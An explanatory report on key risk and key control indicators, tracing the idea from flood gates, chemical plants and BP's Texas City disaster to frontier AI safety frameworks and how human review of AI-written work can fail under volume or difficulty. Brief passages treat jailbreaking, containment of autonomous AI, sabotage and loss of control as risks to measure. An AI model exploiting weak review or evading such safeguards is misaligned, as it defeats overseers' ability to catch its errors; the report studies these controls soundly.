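# Key risk and key control indicators in frontier AI risk management, and whether they track human evaluation of AI work

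## What are key risk indicators and key control indicators?

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, and a key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard against that risk is working. Banks and chemical plants track both because a risk and the safeguards against it can change independently. In 2025, researchers proposed using the same pairing for frontier AI, the most capable models currently available. Their KRIs include a model's score on a dangerous task, and their KCIs include how often a developer's safeguards succeed.

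Companies give AI systems a growing amount of work and, as one safeguard, expect someone to review the results before accepting them. Reviewers can fall behind or stop understanding the work, and tests of the model's capabilities would not detect this.

### A river and its flood gates

Suppose a river town has flood gates that close when the water rises. The water level, measured by a gauge, is a risk indicator. The town's engineers test the gates by closing them every month, and the number that seal properly is a control indicator. The gates are a safeguard, which is any measure that lowers a risk (other writers say mitigation, control or barrier).

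The town council has decided to accept flooded streets at most once in a hundred years on average. This is its risk tolerance, the level of risk that an organisation or a society has decided not to exceed. The council cannot read that frequency off a gauge, so it also sets thresholds. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which a decision agreed in advance takes effect. For example, when the water reaches three metres, every gate must have passed a test within the past week. If any gate has not, the police clear the low-lying streets.

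The risk that matters to the people in those streets is the residual risk, which remains once the safeguards are working. It depends on both how often the river runs high and how often the gates fail. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the river rises high enough to flood the town in one year out of ten, and the gates fail one time in twenty when that happens. The streets then flood about once in 200 years (1/10 × 1/20), well within the tolerance. If farmers upstream drain their wetlands and high water comes every second year, the streets flood about once in 40 years, even though the gates' test results do not change. The streets would flood just as often if the river stayed the same but the hinges rusted until the gates failed one time in four, and the gauge would show nothing unusual.

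An official would have had to watch both the river and the gates to notice both changes. The acceptable level of each number also depends on the other. With high water every second year, the gates could fail no more than one time in fifty for the town to stay within its tolerance. If the risk indicator worsens, the control indicator may therefore have to improve to keep the town within that limit.

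Both indicators are proxies, and they can be poor ones. The gauge may be upstream of a tributary and miss the water it adds. A gate that seals in calm water in June may not seal in December with a tree trunk caught in it. Counting the gates would be a worse control indicator than testing them, because the count would stay the same while the hinges rusted.

### The if-then idea in frontier AI

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this logic to AI developers by requiring a control indicator to reach its threshold if the matching risk indicator reaches its own. The if-then form comes from *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* by Karnofsky (2024), who had helped develop the idea in 2023. In such a commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards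 are not ready.

Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. If a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, then its developer must meet two conditions. Determined users must reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and a terrorist group must be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. The second condition is necessary because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model, or even store it.

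People who disagree about when, or whether, a dangerous capability will arrive can still agree on the rule, which is part of its appeal. It requires strong safeguards next year if the capability arrives then, and little more than regular testing if the capability never arrives.

This capability is hard to test, though. The decisive experiment would be to give novices a model and some laboratory equipment and see whether they could build and release a weapon, but nobody can run it. Developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these would probably make a poor adviser on weapons, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it would make a capable one, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through the work. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards due when tests indicate that the capability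 is near, before anyone has shown that it is present.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Other companies adopted similar documents, and regulators later built on them.

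OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to pairing a KRI with a KCI, though it doesn't use those names. It defines two capability levels. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and the safeguards must be in place while it is still in development. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company writes one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and an internal advisory group reads both to assess the residual risk. The levels are described in words, however, so somebody has to judge whether a model fits them.

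OpenAI had to apply the Critical level in 2026. It concluded that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could find unreported security holes and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. It released the model on 3 September, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026). The rule therefore affected what OpenAI did, although it was unfinished when the company needed it. The 2025 text had no standard for Critical safeguards and required OpenAI to halt further development until one existed. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the document as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds.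 By November, it was evaluating both models and safeguards at each stage of development and deployment and requiring a safety review before a model could advance, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

After more than two years with its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the "if" conditions, which were capability levels fixed in advance, had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not establish that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

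Anthropic has since loosened the "then" as well. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still maps capability thresholds to safeguards, but it separates what the company plans to do from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the world might be less safe. The presence of a threshold in a safety framework is therefore not enough to show how firmly the developer has committed to acting on it.

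### Delegated AI work and the people who check it

Delegated AI work is the code, experiments, analyses or decisions that people hand to AI systems and then accept or reject. Human evaluation is people's checking and understanding of that work, well enough to accept it, correct it or stop it. (AI developers also use "evaluation" for tests of a model's capabilities. Human evaluation concerns the work that the model hands back.)

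*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which studies the use of AI to carry out AI research and development, similarly includes both checking and understanding in its definition of oversight. Under that definition, someone has oversight to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI outputs for errors. Oversight is therefore incomplete if a manager signs off on changes without understanding them, or if an expert understands the changes but has no power to stop them.

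Human review can come under strain when AI increases the volume of work, as in this invented but fairly ordinary case. An engineer at a software company approves every code change before it goes into the product. Her colleagues send her six changes a day, and she spends half an hour on each, or three hours in total. Then the company gives the team four AI agents, which are systems that take on a task, write and run the code, and return a finished change. Now she receives 24 changes a day but still has only three hours to review them.

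She could give each change seven and a half minutes, or read six properly and approve the other eighteen unread. She could also hold the eighteen back, but then her queue would grow by eighteen every day and the company would lose much of the speed it wanted from the agents. If she does either of the first two, the company's records will look excellent, because they will show that a person approved every change and that approvals have quadrupled.

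She understands each change when she has time to read it, but there are too many for the hours available. It would help to add a second reviewer, slow the agents down, or sort the changes by how much damage a mistake could do and read the most dangerous ones in full.

On another day the agents send her a single change. It replaces the part of the product that decides which tasks run first, and the argument that the new method always works uses mathematics she has never studied. She spends the full three hours on it and still cannot tell whether it is right. The problem is the difficulty of the work, and a second engineer with the same training would be just as stuck. She needs a specialist, or an explanation she can follow and test. A proof that a computer can check would settle whether the mathematics is valid, but she would still have to judge whether the theorem describes what the product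 is meant to do.

Chan and colleagues study the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that AI work needs and the oversight it gets. Automated researchers can increase the need for oversight by producing more experiments, code and decisions per day than people do. People are less able to provide that oversight when results are harder to understand or errors are harder to notice. Even when people can provide it, an organisation may decide not to because of the cost, or may simply neglect it.

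The two problems can also make each other worse. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to find errors. If that is right, an engineer who skims for a year because there are too many changes to review may struggle with changes she would once have found easy. Ordinary office statistics would detect the excess volume better than the loss of understanding. A growing queue or less time per change points to volume, but a reviewer who spends an hour on a change, fails to understand it and approves it anyway leaves much the same record as one who understood it completely.

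More delegation does not necessarily mean worse oversight. Chan and colleagues list several ways in which AI could narrow the oversight gap. Agents that take over routine work may free people to check things, though a company may well use the time to build more capable models. AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, and developers can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept. Automated tools may catch errors more cheaply than people can, and more capable models may make fewer errors. They compare this with higher-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend, even though they no longer write the machine's instructions. One would have to measure which of these effects dominates in a given company and year.

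### Human evaluation as a safeguard

Developers already rely on oversight when they reason about risk. OpenAI's framework classifies fully automated AI research as a Critical capability partly because progress could become too fast for the company's current oversight practices to identify and mitigate new risks. Anthropic's policy lists code review among the measures a developer would probably need to argue that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage, but that entry does not specify whether people or AI systems do the reviewing.

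People who review AI work are a safeguard, like the flood gates. Their reviews can become less effective even when the risk stays the same, and more work or harder work demands more of them. Counting approvals is as little use as counting gates, because the number can hold steady while the protection gets worse. Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review, which is roughly how often this safeguard fails. Does anyone measure how well human review is working?

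## How do chemical plants and banks use these indicators?

Chemical companies have spent about twenty years working out how to measure whether their safeguards, some of which are people, still work. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), developed an influential method with the chemical industry's trade association. Its guide, *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), often called HSG254, covers process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. Preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents is called personal safety, and a plant can do that well even while its pipes are corroding.

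HSE worried that companies mostly counted incidents. A company that does this discovers a broken safeguard only when something goes wrong, and chance often determines whether the result is a small spill or a catastrophe. Audits help, but they may be too infrequent to catch a rapid decline, or auditors may check that the right system exists without checking that it works. HSE noted that major accidents often surprised senior managers, who had sincerely believed that their controls were working.

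### Two indicators for each safeguard

HSE's worked example is a site that stores liquid chemicals, including petrol, methanol and concentrated sulphuric acid, in two groups of 80 tanks. Ships unload at a jetty, staff pump the liquid through pipelines into the tanks, and drivers load it into road tankers.

The company first puts someone in charge of the indicators and involves its senior managers. It then asks what could go wrong. A tank could overflow, for example, because its gauge fails or because someone sends the liquid to the wrong tank. For each event, the company lists its safeguards, which HSE calls risk control systems. The safeguards against overfilling are instruments and alarms, operating procedures, communication during transfers and staff competence.

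For each safeguard, the company writes down what counts as success. The alarms succeed if they correctly indicate when conditions go beyond safe limits. The company then chooses a lagging indicator, which shows when the safeguard has failed to achieve this. For the alarms, HSE chose the number of safety-critical instruments and alarms that do not operate as designed, either in use or during a test. Leading indicators come from routine checks on the work that keeps the safeguard in order. For the alarms, HSE chose the percentages of alarm tests and of repairs completed on schedule. HSE calls this combination of leading and lagging indicators "dual assurance".

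Each leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the point at which the company must alert senior managers to a problem. If the tolerance for late repairs is zero, the company alerts them to every late repair. It might instead alert them only when more than 5% of repairs are late (a made-up figure). HSE wants the management team, rather than the person responsible for the repairs, to set the tolerance because it determines when management will intervene.

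The company must then look into every deviation from a tolerance and investigate every failure that the lagging indicator records. Otherwise, in HSE's view, there is little point in collecting the information. HSE also keeps the list short, with one lagging indicator and at most two leading ones for each safeguard, because busy managers quickly lose interest in a long list. It suggests a single sheet with traffic-light colours. A site can show red if any one of its installations is red, so that a good average doesn't hide a bad installation.

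The two kinds of indicator sometimes conflict. If tests and repairs are on schedule but alarms keep failing, the safeguard is probably ineffective. If the leading indicators look bad but nothing has failed, HSE says the company is probably measuring something too far removed from what keeps the plant safe. For instance, it might be counting completed induction courses when safety depends on skill at one particular task. But where failures are rare, a clean record may be luck, and a manager who dismisses the leading indicators could be ignoring the only warning.

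HSE applies the same method to people. For staff who transfer chemicals, the leading indicator is the percentage who have the required competence, and the lagging indicator is the number of transfers that go wrong because someone lacked the necessary understanding, knowledge or experience. The company decides what training and experience make a person competent, so it could define competence loosely. For emergencies, HSE chose the percentage of staff who take the correct action. It rejected counting the staff who had received training, because that number would not show whether the emergency arrangements worked.

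### The Texas City explosion

An overfilled tower and a failed alarm contributed to one of the worst American industrial accidents of recent decades, at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005. Workers were restarting the 170-foot tower, which separates the components of a flammable liquid. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how they pumped liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only a short span at the bottom of the tower. At 1.04 p.m. it indicated about 8 feet of liquid, and falling, when there were 158 feet. A second, independent high-level alarm did not sound.

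The liquid overflowed into a pipe, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosions and fires killed 15 people, all in or near office trailers close to the stack, and injured another 180.

BP had started the unit even though workers had reported faults in the level gauge. In earlier years the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and most start-ups of the unit had produced high liquid levels in the tower. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated these events. Under HSE's method, any of them would have been a reason to find out why a safeguard had failed.

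BP's managers were looking instead at the site's rate of recorded injuries, which had been about a third of the industry average. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". But most injuries at a refinery come from falls, vehicles and similar hazards, so the injury rate was a poor guide to the chance of an explosion.

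At the CSB's request, BP set up an independent panel to examine how it managed safety at its five US refineries. The Baker panel, as it is usually known after its chair, former secretary of state James Baker, found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, and that this had created false confidence (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The CSB, which unlike the panel was tasked with finding the cause of the accident, also concluded that the low injury rate at Texas City had misled the company.

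BP did have a better indicator. It counted losses of containment, which are leaks and other releases from equipment meant to hold a substance. The annual count at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and the CSB described it as "tracked but not managed". Half of most workers' bonus at the refinery depended on cutting costs and a tenth on safety, which BP measured by injuries rather than releases. The refinery also had a target of completing 90% of its process safety actions on time. It completed 95% on time in 2002 but 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible noted that the rate had fallen since BP dropped the measure from its bonus formula.

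More paperwork would not necessarily have helped, because the CSB found that staff at the refinery commonly checked off safety requirements they had not met. An indicator built from those forms could have looked excellent despite the unmet requirements.

### What oil and chemical companies report

After Texas City, the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, to work with the United Steelworkers union on a common standard. API published the result, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010. API (2026) announced the fourth and current edition on 6 August.

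The standard sorts indicators into four tiers. The definitions below follow the 2010 text, as it appears in the National Research Council's *Identification and Use of Process Safety Metrics* (2011), and the later *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body.

| Tier | What a company counts | Example | Intended audience |
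|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | A leak that leads officials to evacuate nearby homes | Public |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A leak that injures a worker who needs treatment but misses no work | Public |
| 3 | Events that tested the safeguards but stopped short of a Tier 1 or Tier 2 release | A safety system has to activate to prevent a leak | Internal |
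| 4 | The performance of individual safeguards and routines | The number of emergency drills completed | Internal |

To compare sites of different sizes, companies divide the number of events by the total hours worked and multiply by 200,000, roughly the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. A refinery with three Tier 1 events in four million working hours would have a rate of 0.15.

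API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for public reporting and keeps Tiers 3 and 4 internal because their indicators are unique to each facility. One plant's list of critical alarms, for example, can't be usefully compared with another's. As a result, the public figures mostly describe safeguards that have already failed. People living near a refinery can learn how many serious leaks it had last year, but not how many of its alarms are overdue for a test.

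Even the public counts depend on definitions. In the 2022 guidance, a fire that costs the company $100,000 belongs in Tier 1 and one that costs $2,500 belongs in Tier 2, and API's new edition adjusts such amounts for inflation. An earlier revision moved outdoor spills of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and stopped counting spills of moderate ones. CCPS acknowledged that companies might report fewer events as a result. Someone comparing figures from before and after the revision could mistake that drop for an improvement in safety.

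### Are leading indicators better than lagging ones?

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, thinks the question of whether an indicator is leading or lagging is mostly a distraction. In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), he argues that neither the Baker panel nor HSE used the two terms consistently. The panel criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, but then recommended another one, a combined count of fires, explosions, hazardous releases and process-related injuries. In Hopkins's view, BP's injury rate was a bad guide because it measured the wrong hazard, and having it earlier would not have made it better. He points out that nobody would judge how safely an airline flies by how often its staff get hurt at work.

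HSE classifies failed alarm tests inconsistently. Under its formal definition, an alarm that fails a routine test is a leading signal, because a routine check uncovered the failure, but in its worked example HSE counts the same failure towards the lagging indicator.

Hopkins cares more about whether an indicator measures how well the controls work. The share of alarms tested on schedule measures activity rather than safety. A plant may fall behind on its tests while every alarm works, or complete every test and find that many alarms are broken. A company should therefore look at the test results as well as whether the tests were done on time.

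Measures of activity are also easier to inflate. If managers earn a bonus for the number of people trained, they can in good conscience shorten the course and train more people. They would have to conceal failures to lower the equipment failure rate without improving the equipment. But failures can be hard to count. The Baker panel had to specify what counted as a fire, including soot inside a distillation tower but excluding a blaze in an office rubbish bin.

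Hopkins prefers to count failures in use, provided they happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. If they don't, the company should count earlier events, going back only as far as it needs to find some that are frequent enough. An entire industry may have enough deaths each year for the death rate to be informative, but a single site can go many years without one and has to count leaks instead. If a plant needs an alarm only once a decade, it will record no failures in use in most years whether or not the alarm works, so the plant can only find out by testing it.

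Risk indicators and control indicators can each be leading or lagging. To use invented examples, a risk indicator for the storage site might track how often a tank gets too full, and a control indicator might track whether the alarm works when it does.

| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | Large deliveries due next month | Times last year that liquid rose above a tank's safe limit |
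| **Control** | Share of alarms that work when tested | Times last year that liquid rose above the limit and the alarm stayed silent |

Both indicators in HSE's dual assurance concern the same safeguard, so they belong in the bottom row. A company could follow HSG254 fully and still not measure how often it needs its alarms. The pairing that Campos and colleagues proposed for frontier AI combines the two rows, so choosing one leading and one lagging indicator is not enough to produce it.

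### Risk and control indicators in banking

Banks use the terms "key risk indicator" and "key control indicator" in managing operational risk, which is the risk of losing money because of failed processes, people or systems, or because of outside events. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, recommended risk indicators in its 2003 guidance, giving examples such as failed trades, staff turnover and the frequency of errors. In 2011 the committee described how banks attach triggers to such indicators to warn senior staff when a risk approaches its limit. The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, treated indicators of how well controls work as a separate category in its 2010 guidance. One of its examples was the number of computer users whose access rights nobody had reviewed on time.

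Some of these numbers reflect both risk and control. Failed trades may increase because the bank is trading more or because its checks have become worse, and the bank would need a second number to tell which. Suppose a bank's payments double while the same six people check them. The volume of payments is a risk indicator, and the share of planted errors that the checkers find would be a control indicator.

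### Do the indicators predict accidents?

There is less evidence for this common practice than one might expect. CCPS describes smaller Tier 2 releases as a leading indicator of larger Tier 1 releases because both reveal weaknesses in the layers of protection. This reasoning is plausible, but CCPS does not test whether sites with many small releases go on to have more large ones.

Hopkins cites 1978 research by Barry Turner that found warning signs before virtually every major accident. That is a good reason to investigate warning signs, but studies that start from accidents cannot show how often the same signs appear without an accident. Releases at the Texas City refinery increased by half before its disaster, but one refinery also cannot show how often such an increase is followed by a disaster.

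Safety specialists have long drawn accidents as a triangle, with many minor ones at the bottom and a few major ones at the top. According to Hopkins, Andrew Hale argues that many people misread the triangle as meaning that minor accidents lead to major ones. CCPS uses a similar picture for its four tiers. It has a better case for doing so, since its tiers leave out ordinary falls and collisions, but the shape alone is not evidence that reducing the events at the bottom prevents those at the top.

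A proper test would need records from many sites over many years, because major accidents are rare at any one site, and companies would have to count the same things. The National Research Council reports that American companies had used an earlier common measure since the mid-1990s, but that it never won wide acceptance, partly because many people doubted that it was a good indicator of performance. The shared definitions in API's standard should make such a test easier.

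Control indicators also have a more modest justification, which is that they help find controls that need repair. An alarm that fails its test needs repairing whether or not the plant's rate of failed alarm tests predicts next year's explosions. For this purpose, it is enough for the test to resemble the conditions in which people will rely on the alarm.

### What an AI scheme would have to copy

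An AI developer adopting this practice would first name the safeguard, such as human review of AI-written code before release. BP used its injury rate as a single measure of safety, and the rate stayed low while particular safeguards failed.

The developer would then have to test whether the safeguard works. Counting the changes a person has approved is like counting the alarm tests completed on schedule, because both record that an activity took place. Checking whether reviewers find the errors in the changes they review is closer to checking whether the alarm sounds. HSE prefers to measure whether staff take the correct action rather than whether they have attended a course, and nearly the same reasoning applies here.

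It would also need a tolerance, and someone other than the manager of the reviews should set it. A manager whose team is behind schedule has a reason to accept a few more missed errors.

Finally, someone must have the duty and the authority to act when the number passes the tolerance. For code review, they might slow the AI agents down or hold back a release until the reviewers have caught up. BP's count of chemical releases at Texas City did not trigger any required action, and it rose for two years before the explosion.

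## How would a frontier AI developer turn a risk limit into paired indicators?

A count like BP's needs a limit, and the framework that Campos and colleagues published in February 2025 starts with one. Nearly all of them are at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In their framework, a developer first decides how much harm it will accept, then works backwards to the numbers it must watch and the values at which it must act.

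The developer sets a risk tolerance and models how its AI could cause harm. It then chooses KRI thresholds and derives the KCI thresholds that those KRI thresholds require. If it cannot meet the KCI thresholds, it halts development.

### Setting the risk tolerance

Campos and colleagues prefer to state the risk tolerance as a number, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. Where the damage is hard to price, the developer can describe an event in words and limit its probability. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This limit is only illustrative, and it is lax, because at 10% a year such an attack is more likely than not within seven years. The US Federal Aviation Administration, by comparison, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000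 years of continuous flying.

They argue that regulators should set the risk tolerance for AI through a democratic process, as regulators do in other dangerous industries. Until then, developers should set and document their own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept. No developer had stated such a tolerance when they wrote. A developer without one still accepts whatever risk its safeguards leave, but outsiders cannot tell how much that is. The risk can also rise gradually with each new model, because nobody has set a limit.

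The tolerance is a fixed total that the company divides among risks. A company that wants its models to write better code might allot a large share of it to the risk of cyberattacks, which leaves less for every other risk.

### Modelling the routes to harm

The tolerance concerns harm in the world, but developers mostly test what a model can do. A risk model connects the two by describing, step by step, how a capability could lead to harm.

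The developer starts with the risks that researchers have already described, and leaves one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or does not apply. It also asks people inside and outside the company to search for unlisted dangers, a practice called open-ended red teaming. For example, a risk model for biological weapons might assume that an AI helps through what it learned in training. An AI that can read very long documents might instead help by using papers that the user supplies, and the developer would have to revise the model.

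Nuclear engineers draw such routes as trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next, while a fault tree starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For ransomware, the steps might be getting into a company's network, spreading through it, encrypting the files and collecting the ransom. Each step has a probability, and a test of an AI's hacking ability is useful to the extent that it helps estimate one of those probabilities.

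### Any two numbers fix the third

The most important KRIs are internal ones, which measure the developer's own models, especially their capabilities. Campos and colleagues also want developers to watch external KRIs, such as how much cybercriminals use language models, or improvements in the tools that people attach to them. Wider criminal use or better tools can raise the risk from a model even if the model hasn't changed.

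For any tolerance and any KRI threshold, there is a minimum KCI threshold that keeps the risk within the tolerance. The following example uses invented numbers to show how to find it.

Suppose criminals use a developer's model in 20 attacks a year and, without safeguards, each attack has a 2% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 a year. The developer's tolerance is 0.05 a year, or one success every twenty years. Its safeguards can therefore let through only 0.05 ÷ 0.4, or one eighth, of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. They must stop the other 87.5%. In general:

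required share stopped = 1 − tolerance ÷ (attacks per year × chance that each succeeds)

A better model then raises the chance of success to 4%. The developer now expects 0.8 successes a year without safeguards, and the safeguards must stop 93.75% of them. The requirement has risen by only about six percentage points, but the share of attacks that can get through has halved. If the better model also attracted twice as many attackers, that share would halve again and the requirement would rise to almost 97%.

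The same equation works in every direction:

| What is already fixed | What follows |
|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0.05; 4% chance of success | Safeguards must stop 93.75% |
| Tolerance of 0.05; safeguards stop 87.5% | The chance of success can be at most 2% |
| 4% chance of success; safeguards stop 87.5% | 0.1 successes a year, twice the tolerance |

Campos and colleagues think the middle row usually describes developers' situation. Few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so a developer has to treat their strength as fixed and limit the capabilities of its models. The bottom row describes a company that trains the more capable model anyway. Under the framework, it would have to stop development until its safeguards improved. Delaying the release would not be enough, because some harms, such as losing control of a model, could occur during training.

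The paper's own example, also fictional, dates from early 2025 and uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, its developer needs "cyber security level 3" "to keep the risk of causing economic damages below $500M below 1% per year". (The first "below" is presumably a slip for "above".) The level comes from a five-step scale of how hard a model's weights are to steal, which was developed at the research organisation RAND.

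The 60% threshold was not an estimate of where the danger begins, and models have long since passed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports a score of 100% and treats Cybench as no longer informative enough about frontier models. Once models solve every puzzle, the score cannot distinguish a model that barely does so from a far more capable one. A developer using such a KRI would need a harder test ready before models reached the maximum score on the old one.

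The example also includes only one safeguard, security against theft. This would not stop a paying customer from getting the model to help with an attack, so the developer would need at least one more KCI.

### Containment, deployment and assurance

Campos and colleagues call for three kinds of KCI. *Containment* KCIs concern who can get hold of the model. Measures include isolating the computers that store the weights, allowing only approved software to run on them, and guarding against dishonest employees. For an AI that acts on its own, containment also means confining the AI itself. Where continuous measurement is impossible, a developer can use a security level like the one in the Cybench example, if outside auditors confirm it.

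*Deployment* KCIs concern what people can do with the model once they have access, and the accidents it might cause. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check who their customers are. The matching indicators measure how easily someone can jailbreak the model, or get it to do what its safeguards should prevent. A developer could use the model's score on a jailbreak benchmark or the number of jailbroken interactions each month. The monthly count is the weaker indicator because it includes only the jailbreaks the developer notices. It could fall because the safeguards had improved or because the monitoring had got worse. Testers could help distinguish the two by making a known number of jailbreak attempts.

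*Assurance process* KCIs are for models so capable that tests can no longer show them to be harmless. The developer of such a model needs positive evidence that it won't cause serious harm. One suggested indicator is the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse engineer to a given standard of accuracy. Even a high percentage might not be reassuring, because dangerous behaviour could depend on the unexplained components. Campos and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated an assurance process that could give strong guarantees for large language models. They asked developers for credible plans to create one, but their own rule, read strictly, would require a developer that needed such a process and lacked it to halt.

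None of the paper's examples measures how well people check the work that a model does for them.

A KCI can also summarise several safeguards in one number, so that a developer can decide how much protection it needs before deciding how to provide it. In the invented example, suppose that refusals stop 70% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and a filter stops 60% of the rest. Together they stop 88% (1 − 0.3 × 0.4), just above the required 87.5%. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter. If the filter stops only half of the attacks that get past the model, the total drops to 85% and the developer misses its threshold. The developer would have to test the two safeguards together to know whether it meets the threshold.

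### Keeping the register

The developer records all this in a risk register, which every employee can consult and someone must keep up to date. The left column below follows the fields that Campos and colleagues suggest, and the entries continue the invented example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk owner | The head of the coding product |
| Risk level of the riskiest model | 0.4 successful attacks a year before safeguards, 0.05 after |
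| KRIs | Results on hacking tests; reports of criminals using language models |
| Safeguards and KCIs | Refusals and a filter; the share of test attacks that they stop together |
| Link between KRI and KCI | If the chance of success reaches 4%, safeguards must stop 93.75%, leaving 0.05 a year |
| Action plan | The security team installs a better filter by March |

The risk owner is a senior manager who makes the decisions about that risk. A chief risk officer runs the process and challenges those decisions but owns none of the risks. The board oversees both, and independent auditors test whether the process and the safeguards work.

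The developer can do most of this work before the final training run, including building its risk models, setting the tolerance and choosing the thresholds. It can also use scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the computing power used in training and a model's performance, to predict which KRI thresholds the model will cross. An early forecast is valuable because strong security takes a long time to build. Starting early also means that the developer makes the hard choices before it has a release date to protect.

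During training, the developer repeats the tests at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power used has grown by a set amount. Its testers have to try as hard as a real attacker would, with similar tools and plenty of computing time, because a weaker test could miss a crossed threshold. The developer also continues red teaming and revises its thresholds if the testers find something unexpected.

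Monitoring continues after release because new tools can make an unchanged model more dangerous. Release also provides better KRIs, since usage logs and reports of real attacks are closer to harm than any benchmark. A developer can decide in advance how many AI-assisted attacks would require stronger safeguards. This threshold offers some protection if the original risk model was too optimistic, but only after some harm has occurred.

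### From a test score to an amount of harm

The arithmetic is easy once the 2% is known, but estimating that number from a model's test scores is the weakest part of the framework. A footnote to the Cybench example describes such links as challenging to establish with current practices. The paper's conclusion adds that existing methods cannot rigorously show that a given KCI threshold keeps the risk within the tolerance.

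Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts in a structured way, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done for power plants. In a Delphi study, experts make their own estimates, learn what the others think and then revise. One suggested question is which hacking task a model would have to complete before it added ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. A benchmark made of such tasks would have a real-world meaning from the start.

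Several of the same researchers soon tried something similar in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). They studied one step of an attack, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware inside a large company. Professional forecasters had estimated the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five Cybench puzzles of increasing difficulty, which the fastest human teams had solved in between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had an AI that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

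The experts thought the models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. In the invented example, suppose malware is one step of the attack and the other steps stay the same. The overall chance of success would then rise from 2% to between 3.2% and 5.2%. The safeguards could let through at most about one attack in 13 at the low end of that range, and about one in 21 at the high end.

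This spread came largely from a disagreement about what the puzzles measure. The experts worked in two groups. On the fourth puzzle, the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two in the other group both gave 33%. The more worried group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from an AI that could solve hard technical problems. The other group thought that real malware development was much messier than a self-contained puzzle and that few criminals would know how to use the AI well.

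Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap", and conclude that more puzzles of this kind would not close it. They recommend more realistic tests, including uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI. The study is stronger evidence that experts disagree than it is for any particular percentage, because the exercise lasted just two hours and only five people's answers counted for the harder puzzles. Some participants also felt pulled to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

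### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattack

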